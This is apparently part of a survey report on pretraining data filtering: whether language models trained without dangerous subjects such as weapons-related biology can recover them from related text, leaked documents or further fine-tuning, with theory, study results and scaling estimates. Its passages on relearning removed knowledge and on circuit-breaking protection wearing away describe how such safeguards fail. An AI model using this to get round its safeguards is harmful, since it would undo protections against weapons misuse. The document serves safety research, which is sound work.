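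An inference can also be harder in one direction than in the other. A model that reads two primes before their product has to multiply to predict what comes next, while one that reads the product first has to factor it. Finzi and colleagues tested this kind of asymmetry on cellular automata, which are rows of binary cells that change step by step according to a fixed rule. Under rule 30, their model predicted the row after eight steps as well as is theoretically possible, but predictions of the starting row from the result stayed short of the theoretical best. Related text may likewise require a model to infer removed material in the harder direction. For example, a cook can roughly predict how a dish will taste from its recipe, but would have trouble working out the recipe from a description of the taste.

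In another experiment the researchers ran three rules for 48 steps on rows of 64 cells and trained language models to predict the outcome. With rule 15 the loss fell fast and levelled off. The models made no progress on rule 30, and on rule 54 the loss kept falling slowly as compute increased. All three rules are equally short, so the simplicity of a subject's laws is a poor guide to how much a model can work out from examples.

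If a filtered subject resembles rule 54, a larger model may reconstruct parts of it that a small one couldn't from the same text, but extra compute won't help much if the subject resembles rule 30. Tests on small models may therefore underestimate what larger models can recover. Finzi and colleagues measure the structure that a model with limited compute can extract from data, which they call epiplexity, and expect it typically to grow with the compute budget. But they stress that epiplexity doesn't measure whether the structure is useful for any particular task, so developers can't use it to determine which kind of subject they have.

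AlphaZero, a game-playing program, is an extreme case of derivation. It learned chess from the rules and from games against itself, with no human games, and reached superhuman strength. Chess suits this method unusually well because the rules determine who has won, so the program could generate as many correctly scored games as it needed.

### The domain-adaptation bound

Learning theorists have long studied a problem close to filtering, in which a model trains on one domain, the source, and then has to work in another, the target. A spam filter trained on some people's email and then used by someone else is a typical case. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved an upper limit on the target error of a yes/no classifier $h$ drawn from a class $\mathcal{H}$. Leaving out a correction for finite samples, it is

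$$\varepsilon_T(h) \le \varepsilon_S(h) + \tfrac{1}{2}\, d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}(D_S, D_T) + \lambda$$

Here $\varepsilon_S$ and $\varepsilon_T$ are error rates on the source and the target. The term $\lambda$ is the combined error, on both domains, of the best joint predictor $h^*$, the single classifier for which that sum is lowest. The divergence $d$ compares how often two classifiers disagree in each domain:

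$$d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}(D_S, D_T) = 2 \sup_{h, h' \in \mathcal{H}} \left| \Pr_{S}[h \ne h'] - \Pr_{T}[h \ne h'] \right|$$

It is large when some pair of classifiers can agree on nearly all of the source and still disagree on much of the target.

The bound holds because $h$ can be wrong on the target only where $h^*$ is wrong or the two disagree. Their rate of disagreement on the target is at most their rate on the source plus half the divergence. On the source, they can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, so that rate is at most the sum of their source errors. Adding these terms gives the bound, where $\lambda$ is the sum of $h^*$'s source and target errors. With a source error of 5%, a divergence of 0.2 and a $\lambda$ of 4%, the target error is at most 19%.

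For a data filter, the source is the remaining text and the target is the removed subject. The unfiltered baseline is trained on both, so its combined error is a rough upper bound on $\lambda$, which should be low if the baseline is good. The main uncertainty is then the divergence. Many possible models predict the adjacent content equally well but differ on the removed subject, and training on the adjacent content alone may not produce the right one.

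The bound is rarely tight, mainly because the divergence is calculated for the worst pair of classifiers in the whole class. Ben-David and colleagues show how to estimate a closely related divergence by training a classifier to tell the two domains apart. If it misclassifies only 5% of each domain, the divergence is at least 1.8. Half of that, 0.9, goes into the bound, which then allows a target error above 90%, when tossing a coin would give 50%. A topic filter needs this sort of classifier, and the better it separates the target domain from adjacent content, the less the theorem guarantees about transfer between them.

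*Practicality of generalization guarantees for unsupervised domain adaptation with neural networks* (2023) identifies two more difficulties. Researchers can't estimate $\lambda$ without labelled examples from the target. The correction for finite samples depends on the VC dimension, a measure of how many different labellings a class of models can produce. For modern neural networks, this correction can easily exceed the highest possible error rate.

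A small divergence isn't enough either, as *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) explains, citing earlier counterexamples. Suppose a model learns from French road rules that cars keep to the right, and then gets the same questions about Britain with the country left out. The questions look identical, so the divergence is zero, and the model makes no errors on the source, but it gets every British question wrong. $\lambda$ accounts for the whole failure, because no single answer is correct in both countries. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) concludes more generally that making two domains look alike cannot supply labels the source has no information about.

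A more basic problem is that the theorem limits how badly a model can do on the target, while a developer who filters out a dangerous subject needs a limit on how *well* it can do. A filtered model could make no errors and still satisfy a bound of 90%.

### Conditions for composition

Sometimes a filter leaves every ingredient of an ability in the training text and removes only the documents that combine them. Recovery then depends on compositional generalization, which means handling a new combination of parts that were each learned separately. Wiedemer, Mayilvahanan and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Generalization from First Principles*, proved a set of conditions that guarantee it. They assume that the data has the form

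$$f(z) = C\big(\varphi_1(z_1), \ldots, \varphi_K(z_K)\big)$$

Each component $z_k$ passes through its own function $\varphi_k$, and a composition function $C$ combines the results. In the running example, an image contains two simple shapes. Each $\varphi_k$ draws one shape, and $C$ lays one drawing over the other.

Their main conditions are these:

- Every value of each component that occurs in the test also occurs somewhere in training, though perhaps never with the same partners. They call this compositional support.
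- Training shows each component in enough different combinations to reveal everything it contributes, which they call sufficient support. If the front shape always covers the same part of the one behind, a model can't learn what that part looks like.
- The model joins its components with the same function $C$ that produced the data.
- The model fits the training data perfectly.

The proof also needs some technical assumptions, such as smoothness.

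The researchers trained two models on 100,000 images in which one shape varied while the other kept to a base form. One model had the composition function built in, and the other was an ordinary network. They measured accuracy with $R^2$, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always predicting the average. On combinations like those in training, the model with the built-in function scored 0.957 and the ordinary network scored 0.948. Over all combinations, the first model still scored 0.951, but the ordinary network fell to −0.500. It had seen all the parts in training but had not learned to combine them in new ways.

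Breaking the conditions had roughly the effect the theory predicts. When the researchers left out a range of positions for one shape, the model with built-in composition failed exactly in that range. When the shapes always overlapped so much that parts of one stayed hidden, its score over all combinations dropped to 0.589. But another version, which handled transparency, broke the sufficient-support condition and still scored 0.979. The conditions are therefore sufficient for generalization but not necessary, so a developer can't prove that a filter works by showing that one of them fails.

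These results suggest that a filter's effect depends on what it removes. If it removes only the documents that join two permitted subjects, the training data still covers each subject, and the filter works only if the model can't combine them. If it removes everything about one subject, the theorem gives no way to recover it. Wiedemer and colleagues note that in language the composition function isn't known in advance, so a model has to learn it. Their guarantee therefore doesn't extend to language models, and only experiments can show how well those models combine skills.

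### Could a model re-derive what humans once invented?

A common argument against filtering is that a capable enough model could re-derive any removed technology, because humans did it once. It needs roughly four premises:

1. Humans developed the technology from knowledge that did not include it.
2. The filtered text contains the relevant knowledge they started from.
3. The model can carry out every inference they made, at a cost that somebody will pay.
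4. What they added was inference alone, without new observations.

The premise about starting knowledge is true of anything humans invented. The text left after filtering plausibly also contains most of what the inventors had read, plus decades of later science. However, a very wide filter could remove much of this material, and some practical know-how may never have been published. The premise about inference becomes easier to accept as models improve, although the factoring example shows that an inference that is possible in principle can still be infeasible.

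The last premise is the weak one, because inventors had experiments as well as texts. A computational physicist who writes as titotal makes this case against Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk. Yudkowsky claimed that a superintelligence watching a webcam would be considering general relativity as a hypothesis by the third frame of a falling apple. titotal answers that the video doesn't contain the evidence. Two apples half a metre apart attract each other with a force of a few trillionths of a newton, and a gentle breeze pushes on an apple billions of times harder. To measure gravity between objects in a laboratory, Henry Cavendish needed a 160-kilogram ball, a special balance and an enclosure to keep out the wind. The still image of an apple in titotal's essay was made with software that contained neither Newton's gravity nor Einstein's.

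Einstein trusted general relativity before astronomers had confirmed that the sun bends starlight, but he was building on Maxwell's equations and the constant speed of light, both of which rest on experiments. He also knew of a small drift in Mercury's orbit that Newton's theory couldn't explain and that only very precise observations could detect.

This reply is weaker against a language model than against a machine with a webcam, because training text records the results of centuries of experiments, including Cavendish's. The main question about a removed technology is therefore whether published results in neighbouring fields already contain the observations it depends on. Some inventions mostly combined known effects, and for those the fourth premise is nearly true. Others came from trying hundreds of variants and keeping what worked. If nobody reported those trials outside the removed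 literature, and nothing else in the remaining text predicts their results, the data-processing inequality implies that a model can't recover the results by reasoning.

Partial recovery can still matter. Suppose one of 1,000 equally likely variants works, and a model can use general theory to rule out 900 of them. It has gained only 3.3 of the 10 bits it needs, but it has removed nine-tenths of the experimental work. A model that can run experiments or search the web can also get information from outside its training text, so the inequality no longer limits it to what the filter left.

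A more radical version of the argument appeared in an online forum discussion of filtering. One participant imagined a perfect filter, which would remove all dangerous knowledge without lowering the model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. Another doubted that this is strictly possible, because the ordinary knowledge it tests, "fit well enough, requires inventing the universe". The idea seems to be that a model that predicts ordinary science perfectly must have learned the underlying laws, and that the dangerous subject follows from them. The same participant conceded that a filter might still work in practice, because deriving something step by step could be much harder for a model that has never learned the pattern. A reply questioned whether "fit well enough" describes anything real.

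MMLU has about 14,000 test questions with four options each, so its answer key holds at most 28,000 bits, or 3.5 kilobytes. A lookup table of that size would get a perfect score without containing any physics. Predicting all scientific writing as well as possible is far more demanding, and would probably require something closer to real laws. But even a model that had the correct laws would have a great deal left to compute. Finzi and colleagues make a similar point with the Game of Life, a grid of cells with very simple rules. An observer with unlimited computation can simulate the grid, but one with limited computation has to learn about the moving patterns that emerge. A model learning chemistry or biology is probably much more like the limited observer. If the text about the patterns in those fields has been filtered out, the model can't easily replace it with fundamental physics.

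### The mathematical proofs of 2026

The premise about inference gained a lot of support in November 2026. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, worked with its model Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. The proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a programming language for mathematical arguments (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*). The next day, independent mathematicians verified its steps with several proof-checking programs. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University also announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. Their solution was stronger than one OpenAI had released in September.

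No training text contained a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, so the answer cannot have leaked from the training data. The axioms of mathematics already determine whether the hypothesis is true, so the information limit was no obstacle, and the missing piece was the right search. These results go further than the re-derivation argument requires, because no human had found the proof before. The model did not work alone, however, as MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) describes how Alpöge steered the search from a simpler setting towards one where two ideas might work together, and credited Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument.

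The proof is weak evidence about filters because nobody had removed number theory from Claude's training text. The proof was new, but the text covered all of the surrounding subject, including its definitions, methods and partial results. The proof shows that a model can help extend a field it has studied, but not whether it can rebuild one it has never seen.

Mathematics also allows every step to be checked. Yates (2026) explains in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths* that Lean tests whether each step follows from the definitions, assumptions and earlier results. If each line of a 17-million-line chain independently had a one-in-a-million chance of error, the chain would contain 17 mistakes on average and have about a 1 in 24 million chance of containing none. A checker makes such a chain feasible because it catches mistakes while the author can still fix them, even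 where no human can follow the argument. Romero (2026) reports in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* that Alpöge's attempt at a readable version ran to more than 250,000 pages.

Programming has some of the same advantage, since a compiler rejects invalid code and tests catch many other faults. With those tools, a filtered model could correct some of its own errors in a language it had never studied. Laboratory subjects offer much less feedback of this kind. Simulations can check some steps, but a proof checker can't show that an estimate of 124.5 °C for octane's boiling point is more than a degree too low.

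## Language models trained without one subject

No theorem predicts how much virology a model will pick up from general biology, so researchers have to measure it with filtered models.

Four studies from 2025 and 2026 trained language models without text on dangerous subjects or harmless stand-ins for them. O'Brien and colleagues removed biology related to weapons, and Rathi and Radford removed medicine. Roland and colleagues removed virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and code in Lisp, a now-rare programming language. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (2025), Chen, Tucker and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

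| Study | Removed | Model size (parameters) | Related text that stayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | Biology related to weapons | 6.9 billion | Documents with fewer than two listed terms |
| Chen and colleagues | Four kinds of weapons | "Medium" | General chemistry and biology |
| Rathi and Radford | Medicine | 61 million to 1.8 billion | Biology, biochemistry, public health |
| Roland and colleagues | Virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics, Lisp | 50 million to 5 billion | Web text, other papers, other code |

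### What the models read

O'Brien and colleagues trained their models on 550 billion tokens. The first 500 billion were web text, and the last 50 billion were a richer mix, about 30% of it academic papers and Wikipedia. They included that much science because filtering would have had little effect on a baseline that had learned little about the target domain. They trained until the baseline passed 50% on WMDP-Bio. The strict filter removed 9.4% of the documents in the final mix, a slightly larger share than in the web text, and the researchers repeated a little of the remaining text so that the filtered models trained on the same total.

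Rathi and Radford trained models of six sizes on educational web pages. They counted symptoms, treatments, human physiology, immunology, virology and neurology as medicine. Their definition left out public health, epidemiology, psychiatry, pregnancy and childcare, as well as genetics and biochemistry with no medical use. Their filtered models were therefore still trained on a lot of text about health and living things.

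Roland and colleagues used 16 billion tokens of general text and 40 million tokens for each of the four subjects (0.25% of the total) to train their 800-million-parameter models. They trained one model with none of the four subjects and four more with a single subject added back. They labelled text by its source, so a virology paper from their biomedical collection counted as virology, but an ordinary web page about viruses counted as general text. The models trained without virology could therefore still learn some of it directly from such pages.

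Chen and colleagues compared several classifiers and chose a small language model they had fine-tuned on labelled examples. They drew the filtered dataset from a larger pool so both models could train on the same number of documents.

To measure directly how much related text substitutes for filtered text, researchers would need to train a model without either. None of the four groups did this in their main comparisons. On multiple-choice tests, the chance score can replace that model's score if we assume the model would only guess. The share of the unfiltered model's above-chance score that the filtered model keeps is then a rough upper limit on how much the related text restored, because leakage and test-taking skill also raise that share.

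### How much of the test score survives

Chen and colleagues report their results as a share of this kind:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{accuracy}_{\text{filtered}} - \text{accuracy}_{\text{chance}}}{\text{accuracy}_{\text{baseline}} - \text{accuracy}_{\text{chance}}}$$

The researchers tested their models on multiple-choice questions from WMDP, the larger benchmark that includes WMDP-Bio. The baseline got 33.7% right and the filtered model 30.8%. Guessing would get 25%, so the baseline was 8.7 points above chance and the filtered model 5.8, which gives a score of 5.8/8.7, or 0.67. The filter removed a third of the above-chance performance, which is the 33% reduction the researchers report. Accuracy fell by 2.9 percentage points, about 9% of the baseline's 33.7%. Each accuracy has a margin of 0.4 points, so the 33% reduction is uncertain by about 6 percentage points in either direction.

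Two-thirds of the above-chance score survived filtering, but adjacent content probably doesn't explain all of it. Chen and colleagues evaluated their classifiers on harmful and harmless documents that a language model had written as answers to test questions. These documents differ from real web pages. One classifier did best on them, yet when it was added to the filter as a second check, the filtered model scored slightly higher than the baseline on the weapons questions. The researchers suspect that the artificial documents were a poor guide to real ones. They also read samples of the flagged text and found that it matched what they wanted to remove. Reading flagged text can reveal wrongful removals but not the documents that a classifier missed, so missed documents could account for a good part of the surviving score.

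Applied to O'Brien and colleagues' strict filter, the same formula gives very different answers for different versions of one test:

| Test | Baseline | Filtered | Above-chance score kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons questions (Chen and colleagues) | 33.7% | 30.8% | 67% |
| WMDP-Bio, all questions (O'Brien and colleagues) | 52.8% | 39.9% | 54% |
| WMDP-Bio, guessable from the options alone | 73.3% | 49.1% | 50% |
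| WMDP-Bio, the remaining questions | 43.2% | 34.7% | 53% |
| WMDP-Bio, cloze version | 36.3% | 24.4% | None |

The filtered model lost half its above-chance score on the 405 guessable questions. Removing biology should have had little effect if these questions required only test-taking skill. The researchers had picked them out using three much larger language models, which were presumably trained on plenty of biology text. Some of what looks like test-taking skill is therefore probably background knowledge about which answers sound right.

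In the cloze version, where the model never sees the options side by side, it showed none of the filtered capability. The biology left in the training text seems to have been enough for the model to rule out some implausible options, but not enough to make the correct answer the most likely one by itself. The cloze result is probably more relevant to misuse, since a person with a real question has no list of four answers to choose from.

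Filtering affected related subjects much less. O'Brien and colleagues' strict filter lowered the score on MMLU, an exam in 57 subjects, from 44.9% to 43.2%, and scores on three tests of common sense and reading stayed about the same. The researchers tested high-school and college biology separately because they wanted to preserve it. They describe the effects on general capabilities as minor, but their finding of no net loss applies only to subjects outside biology. Chen and colleagues found no significant drop in school and college chemistry and biology with their chosen filter, but scores in these subjects were the first to fall when they made the filter too aggressive.

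A model can keep general biology and still fail to recover the specialist facts that build on it. The data-processing inequality gives reason to expect this if those facts are mostly arbitrary details.

Rathi and Radford found the same separation between biology and medicine. Their 1.8-billion-parameter filtered models scored around chance on questions from Indian medical entrance exams and the American licensing exam. They matched the baseline on the humanities and on science outside biology and medicine. Token filtering slightly lowered the biology score, as one would expect for a subject so close to the one removed. The biochemistry, genetics and public health in the training text did not measurably restore the clinical knowledge that these exams test.

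### What filtered models write about a missing subject

Rathi and Radford also trained their largest models to chat, because exam scores near chance don't show how a model responds to a question it can't answer. They asked the models health questions that people commonly type into search engines, and another language model graded the answers. The models trained with token filtering were about four times less coherent and relevant than the baseline, and ten times less correct, though the caption of the accompanying chart puts the loss of correctness at up to 20 times. Document filtering did less damage.

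One sample question asked how to tell a cold from Covid. The baseline described a sore throat, a runny nose and how long a cold usually lasts. The filtered models took "cold" to mean low temperature. The one trained with token removal answered that a cold is a lack of heat, usually below 10 °C, and that Covid is much the same. It had learned the everyday meaning of the word from ordinary text, but could not learn from that text that the question was about an illness.

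Another question was whether diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, can be corrected. The baseline described laser surgery and injections. The document-filtered model described diabetes instead, getting the roles of the pancreas and insulin roughly right, and never mentioned the eye. It had evidently learned something about diabetes but nothing about this rarer complication. The model trained with loss masking recommended a healthy diet and regular exercise, and the one trained with token removal wrote vaguely about therapy.

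Leakage explains the document-filtered model's answer better than reconstruction from biology does. Rathi and Radford's document classifier flagged 18% of documents as medical, but only 23% of all documents contained no medical tokens. Most of the documents it didn't flag therefore had at least a few medical words, which a document filter leaves in place. Diabetes is the kind of disease that comes up in passing on a page about cooking or sport.

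The models still learned from the remaining text how to distinguish medical tokens from others. Rathi and Radford trained a simple classifier on each model's internal activity to separate the two. This worked almost as well for filtered models as for the baseline, and the difference shrank as the models grew. Small models trained with token filtering had much more trouble telling neurology papers from infectious disease papers. Rathi and Radford think a filtered model mainly learns to separate words it has trained on from words it hasn't, which would let it recognize medical text as unfamiliar without knowing anything about medicine.

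Removing tokens instead of whole documents can help a developer who wants a model to decline questions on one subject. When the researchers trained the models to decline health questions and answer everything else, the model with token removal declined health questions twice as often as the baseline, with no notable rise in other refusals. The document-filtered model refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones.

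### Where ordinary text restores more

Children's stories are at the other extreme from medicine. Roland and colleagues took about 2 million short stories, each labelled with one of 48 topics, and trained 26-million-parameter models without some of the topics. The four held-out topics were deadlines, alien encounters, bygone eras and cultural traditions. A filtered model had a compute ratio of 0.65 on stories about deadlines, and the average over the removed topics was 0.78. The ratio was 0.96 on the stories that stayed in the training set.

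The other 44 topics also contain most of what such a story needs, and the filtered model's stories lacked only a narrow range of content. Given the opening of a story in which a boy has ten minutes left before a fireworks show, the unfiltered model wrote that time was running out, while the filtered model wrote that he baked cookies with a friend. In another opening, a boy called Samuel heard a strange whirring outside his home. The unfiltered model continued with a spaceship landing in his yard, and the filtered model continued with a little robot.

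These continuations are fluent and sensible, and a reader who didn't know the intended topic would see nothing wrong. But the measure here is whether the story is about a deadline or an alien, and by that measure the remaining training text restored almost nothing in these examples. The researchers chose these single samples as illustrations, so we can't tell from them how often this happens.

Results for research subjects can look similar to those for stories when the model is small. In one comparison at 200 million parameters, Roland and colleagues trained a model on general text only, froze it, and then trained a small add-on module for each specialist subject. When a subject's module is switched off, the model works much like a filtered one on that subject. Its compute ratio on such subjects was 0.61, close to the figure for deadlines. The comparison used a single run, and the model was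 also slightly behind on general text, at 0.94, so lighter general training may explain a little of the shortfall.

A ratio near 0.6 can mean either that related text replaces much of a missing subject, such as virology or nuclear physics, or that the baseline never learned the subject properly. The second explanation is more likely here. At that size, the baseline had been trained on only about 10 million tokens on each subject, roughly a hundred books' worth. It could learn little specialist material from so little text, so the model without specialist training could not do much worse.

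### Facts supplied in the prompt, and relearning

O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models nearly matched the baseline when the prompt contained the relevant abstract, because removing a subject from training doesn't remove the ability to read about it. Answering questions about an abstract mostly takes vocabulary, grammar and practice in matching a question to a passage, and the models learned all three from the remaining text.

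The result is weaker evidence of biological understanding than it first appears, because the researchers asked for questions that a non-expert could answer easily with the abstract in hand. A model could therefore succeed by reading carefully. Harder questions that required the model to combine a supplied fact with background knowledge would test whether its knowledge of general biology had prepared it to use new information. The results on medicine suggest some limits to this ability, since Rathi and Radford's models repeated medical words from a question but almost always used them wrongly.

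A filtered model may still be able to use the missing facts when they appear in its prompt. If anyone can find those facts with a search engine, a model that only repeats them adds little, as O'Brien and colleagues point out. A model that can combine and explain a hundred papers would add more. They also see an advantage for a company that runs its model on its own servers, because it could train one filtered model and connect it to a restricted library only for users it trusts. Circuit breaking, a method applied after pretraining, scrambles a model's internal activity when the text concerns the target domain. They found that it made their models worse at using such facts from the prompt.

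The filtered models substantially resisted relearning the subject when they were trained further on about 300 million tokens of text about the removed biology, more than ten times as much as the researchers' comparison methods withstood. If the remaining text had already taught the models the structure of the subject and left only a few details to fill in, they should have caught up quickly, so their slow relearning is modest evidence that related text had not restored much. The researchers note that 300 million tokens is not a large amount in absolute terms.

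A simpler experiment also supports the conclusion that the filtered models had no hidden knowledge of the removed biology. When O'Brien and colleagues trained these models further on Wikipedia text unrelated to biology, their scores on the removed biology did not improve. In models that had learned the biology and then undergone circuit breaking, the same training quickly wore away the protection, and the knowledge that circuit breaking had hidden came back.

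Test scores may overstate how much a filtered model has relearned. O'Brien and colleagues also trained filtered models on deliberately false biology to lower their scores further. In one version, a language model had replaced the specialist content with garbled school-level cell biology. The scores often went up. False statements can't have taught the models the right answers, so the researchers suspect that text resembling biology made them better at exploiting patterns in the questions. Accurate text on related topics could have the same effect, so some of what a filtered model appears to recover from general biology may be familiarity with how biologists write.

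### Why the gap widens with scale

Both groups that trained models of several sizes found that larger filtered models fell further behind their baselines on the removed subject, while the gap on permitted subjects stayed small. Token removal caused a compute slowdown of about 7,000 times on medical text in Rathi and Radford's largest models, and document filtering caused a slowdown of about 30 times. When Roland and colleagues kept virology and removed the other three subjects, the compute ratio on those three fell as the models grew from 50 million to 5 billion parameters.

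Roland and colleagues suggest an explanation, which they call speculation. A small model improves on every subject mainly by learning what all text has in common, such as grammar, frequent words and the usual shape of a sentence. General text teaches these well, so a small filtered model stays close to its baseline. A larger model has already learned most of them, so its further progress on nuclear physics depends increasingly on text about nuclear physics, which the filtered model lacks.

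To see how strong this effect can be, suppose the loss on the removed subject, above its floor, has a generic part of $2C^{-0.25}$ and a specialist part of $0.5\,C^{-0.1}$, where $C$ is training compute in arbitrary units. More compute reduces both parts for the baseline, but only the generic part for the filtered model, whose specialist part stays at 0.5.

| Training compute | Baseline loss above floor | Filtered loss above floor | Compute ratio |
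|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.95 | 1.13 | 42% |
| 10,000 | 0.40 | 0.70 | 4.7% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.19 | 0.56 | 0.15% |

The filtered model's loss halves between the first row and the last, while its compute ratio falls almost three-hundredfold. Its loss can never fall below 0.5, a level the baseline passes at about 2,800 units of compute. Eventually, each tenfold increase in compute cuts the ratio nearly tenfold, because the baseline's loss keeps falling while the filtered model's barely changes.

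So a falling ratio doesn't mean that larger filtered models know less about the removed subject. They probably know more, and their baselines have pulled further ahead. Rathi and Radford observed a pattern of this sort: the loss of their filtered models on medical text kept falling with compute, but along a shallower curve than the baseline's. If the baseline's loss falls as $C^{-\alpha}$ and the filtered model's as $C^{-\alpha'}$, the slowdown grows in proportion to

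$$C^{\,1 - \alpha'/\alpha}$$

If filtering halves the exponent, for example, a hundredfold increase in compute makes the slowdown ten times worse.

The growing distance from the baseline helps a developer judge whether filtering is worth the trouble. To judge whether a filtered model could help with something dangerous, though, the developer needs to know its absolute ability. The two series are less reassuring on that question, because loss on the removed subject still improves with model size. That improvement could come from better prediction of ordinary words, without the model learning any specialist facts. Testing filtered models of each size on specialist questions would separate these possibilities, but models this small show almost no measurable ability on such tests.

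Neither study can separate the effect of a larger model from the effect of more text, because both trained larger models on proportionally more text. In Roland and colleagues' series, the smallest baseline was trained on about 2.4 million tokens on each specialist subject, and the largest on about 250 million. A baseline trained on a hundred times more nuclear physics text would be expected to pull ahead of the filtered model even if its size had stayed the same. If a subject has a limited literature, new text on it eventually runs out, and the baseline's lead might then stop growing while the filtered model continues to gain from text on other subjects.

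Specialist learning apparently starts early and runs alongside generic learning rather than after it, and its share of the remaining improvement changes with scale. Rathi and Radford tried switching the filter on partway through training, in models of up to 521 million parameters. Waiting until 40% of the training was over made filtering about ten times less effective. If models learned medicine only towards the end, the delay should have made little difference.

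### Whether the trend could reverse

Rathi and Radford warn that the trend could reverse in much larger models, because a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few samples that slip through a filter, or from a handful of examples in its prompt, which a search tool could supply. Roland and colleagues are also cautious, since they have not checked whether their trend continues at the scale of the most advanced models.

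Suppose a subject makes up 0.25% of the text, as each one did in Roland and colleagues' mixture, and a filter misses 2% of it, about what O'Brien and colleagues' keyword list missed on its test set. A training set of 100 billion tokens would then contain 5 million leaked tokens. A set of 20 trillion would contain a billion, over three times as much as the text O'Brien and colleagues used to test relearning. The leaked text would be thinly spread and probably less informative than the documents the filter caught, because a page full of technical terms is easiest to detect. But larger models also learn more from each example. Within the sizes tested so far, the growing amount of leaked text has not been enough to close the gap, but that result may not hold with several hundred times more training data.

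O'Brien and colleagues' experiment offers a little evidence from larger training runs. Each of their models took about seven times as much compute as Roland and colleagues' largest and more than 50 times as much as Rathi and Radford's, by the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token. The strictly filtered model still scored at chance on the cloze test, so there was no dramatic recovery at that scale. But the experiment used only one model size, so it can't show a trend, and a modest improvement wouldn't be visible in a score at chance.

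Rathi and Radford expect filtering to remain somewhat useful even if the trend did reverse. A model that lacks the facts would have to work them out at length in its written reasoning before answering, which would give monitoring software much more text to check than if the model simply recalled the answer. This benefit depends on developers being able to read the reasoning, and on the reasoning reflecting how the model reached its answer.

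Both of their reasons for a reversal involve target-domain text, either leaked or supplied later. A larger model might also get better at inferring the missing subject from permitted text, which Rathi and Radford's models failed to do with medicine. The filtered model's loss curve would then steepen at some size and begin to approach the baseline's, even with a perfect filter and an empty prompt. To distinguish this from leakage, researchers would have to train large models on text they were sure contained no trace of the subject.

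## Experiments that vary how much related text is removed

A filtered model always keeps some ability on the target domain, if only because it knows the language. Comparing it with a baseline doesn't show which of the remaining texts that ability came from. To find out, researchers can train several filtered models, removing more of the related text each time. If the related text was useful, the models should get worse at the target domain. Researchers can also keep the related text unchanged and let known amounts of target text through, which shows how much leaked text improves performance.

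### Removing biology's neighbours from Wikipedia

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, trained models on English Wikipedia with and without its biology articles. Wikipedia's classifier scores articles on 64 topics, and they labelled each article with its highest-scoring topic. Biology articles made up 3.7% of the tokens. A narrow filter removed only these articles. A wide filter also removed articles on medicine and health, chemistry, and earth and environment, the topics most likely to contain biology.

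Each model had 254 million parameters and trained for the same number of steps, so the filtered models read more of the permitted topics in place of the removed ones. The researchers converted losses into compute using four finished baselines with 34 million to 254 million parameters. Their averages over three runs correspond to these compute ratios:

| Text tested | Narrow filter | Wide filter |
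|---|---|---|
| Biology | 5% | 4% |
| Medicine, chemistry, earth and environment | 93% | 33% |
| Culture, geography, history and society | 110% | 115% |

With the narrow filter, the model predicted biology about as well as an unfiltered model trained with a twentieth of the compute, which would have about 57 million parameters. The wide filter, which also removed the three neighbouring subjects, lowered this compute ratio by only one more point for biology but by 60 points for those subjects. A developer who chose the wide filter would lose most of the model's ability in chemistry and medicine for almost no further reduction in biology.

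The wide filter also comes close to the third model that the substitutability formula needs, one trained with neither the target text nor the adjacent content. Loss on the fitted curve is proportional to $C^{-\beta}$, so the share of the benefit that the neighbouring subjects supply on their own is

$$S = \frac{0.04^{-\beta} - 0.05^{-\beta}}{0.04^{-\beta} - 1}$$

For exponents between 0.05 and 0.2, this gives 7% to 9%. The ratios are rounded to whole percentages, and that rounding alone means the true figure could be anywhere from zero to about 18%. Even 18% is low for three sciences that overlap so much with biology.

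Two features of the design bias this estimate in opposite directions. Articles on medicine contain some biology, so the wide filter removed leakage as well as adjacent content, and the estimate includes the effects of removing both. The model with the wide filter also trained on more history and geography, and this extra training on ordinary prose may have hidden part of the damage. The second effect is probably small, since the ratio on general subjects rose by only five points.

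A more serious limitation is that the test averages over all of Wikipedia's biology articles. Many of these are short entries on single species, full of Latin names and stock phrases that chemistry would not help a model predict. Chemistry should help more with explanations of how cells work, but that would barely change the average. A model this small also can't reason from chemistry to biology. Shilov and colleagues say that their models are too small for meaningful results on tests such as WMDP, so a much larger model might gain more from the same neighbours.

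Relearning gave a similar result. The researchers fine-tuned the filtered models on an equal mix of biology and other text until they matched the baseline on biology. The model with the narrow filter took 325 steps, or 85 million tokens of biology, and the one with the wide filter took 350 steps, or 92 million. The model with the narrow filter had been trained on medicine and chemistry and relearned biology faster, as expected, but only by about 7%. All the step counts are multiples of 25, so the difference may be a single measurement interval.

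Removing biology text also made the model worse at the neighbouring subjects of medicine, chemistry and the environment. With the narrow filter, the model did only as well on those subjects as a baseline trained with 7% less compute, although it had read more text on them than the baseline had. Shilov and colleagues repeated the experiment with articles on the military and warfare as the target, and history, biography and transportation as the neighbours, and got very similar results.

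### Putting related text back

O'Brien and colleagues tested in the other direction. Their strict keyword filter also removed a lot of harmless biology text. Their milder filter kept flagged documents that the classifier scored below about 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. In the final stage of training, the milder filter removed 5.0% of the documents, about half as many as the strict filter.

For one model, the researchers used the strict filter in the main stage and the milder one in the final stage. To keep the amount of scientific text about the same, they replaced the documents removed in the final stage with others that contained listed terms but had passed the classifier. In that stage, this model was trained on roughly twice as many of these harmless biology documents as the baseline was, while the strictly filtered model was trained on none.

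| Main stage | Final stage | WMDP-Bio, 868 questions | WMDP-Bio, cloze | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | No filter | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% |
| Strict | Strict | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% |
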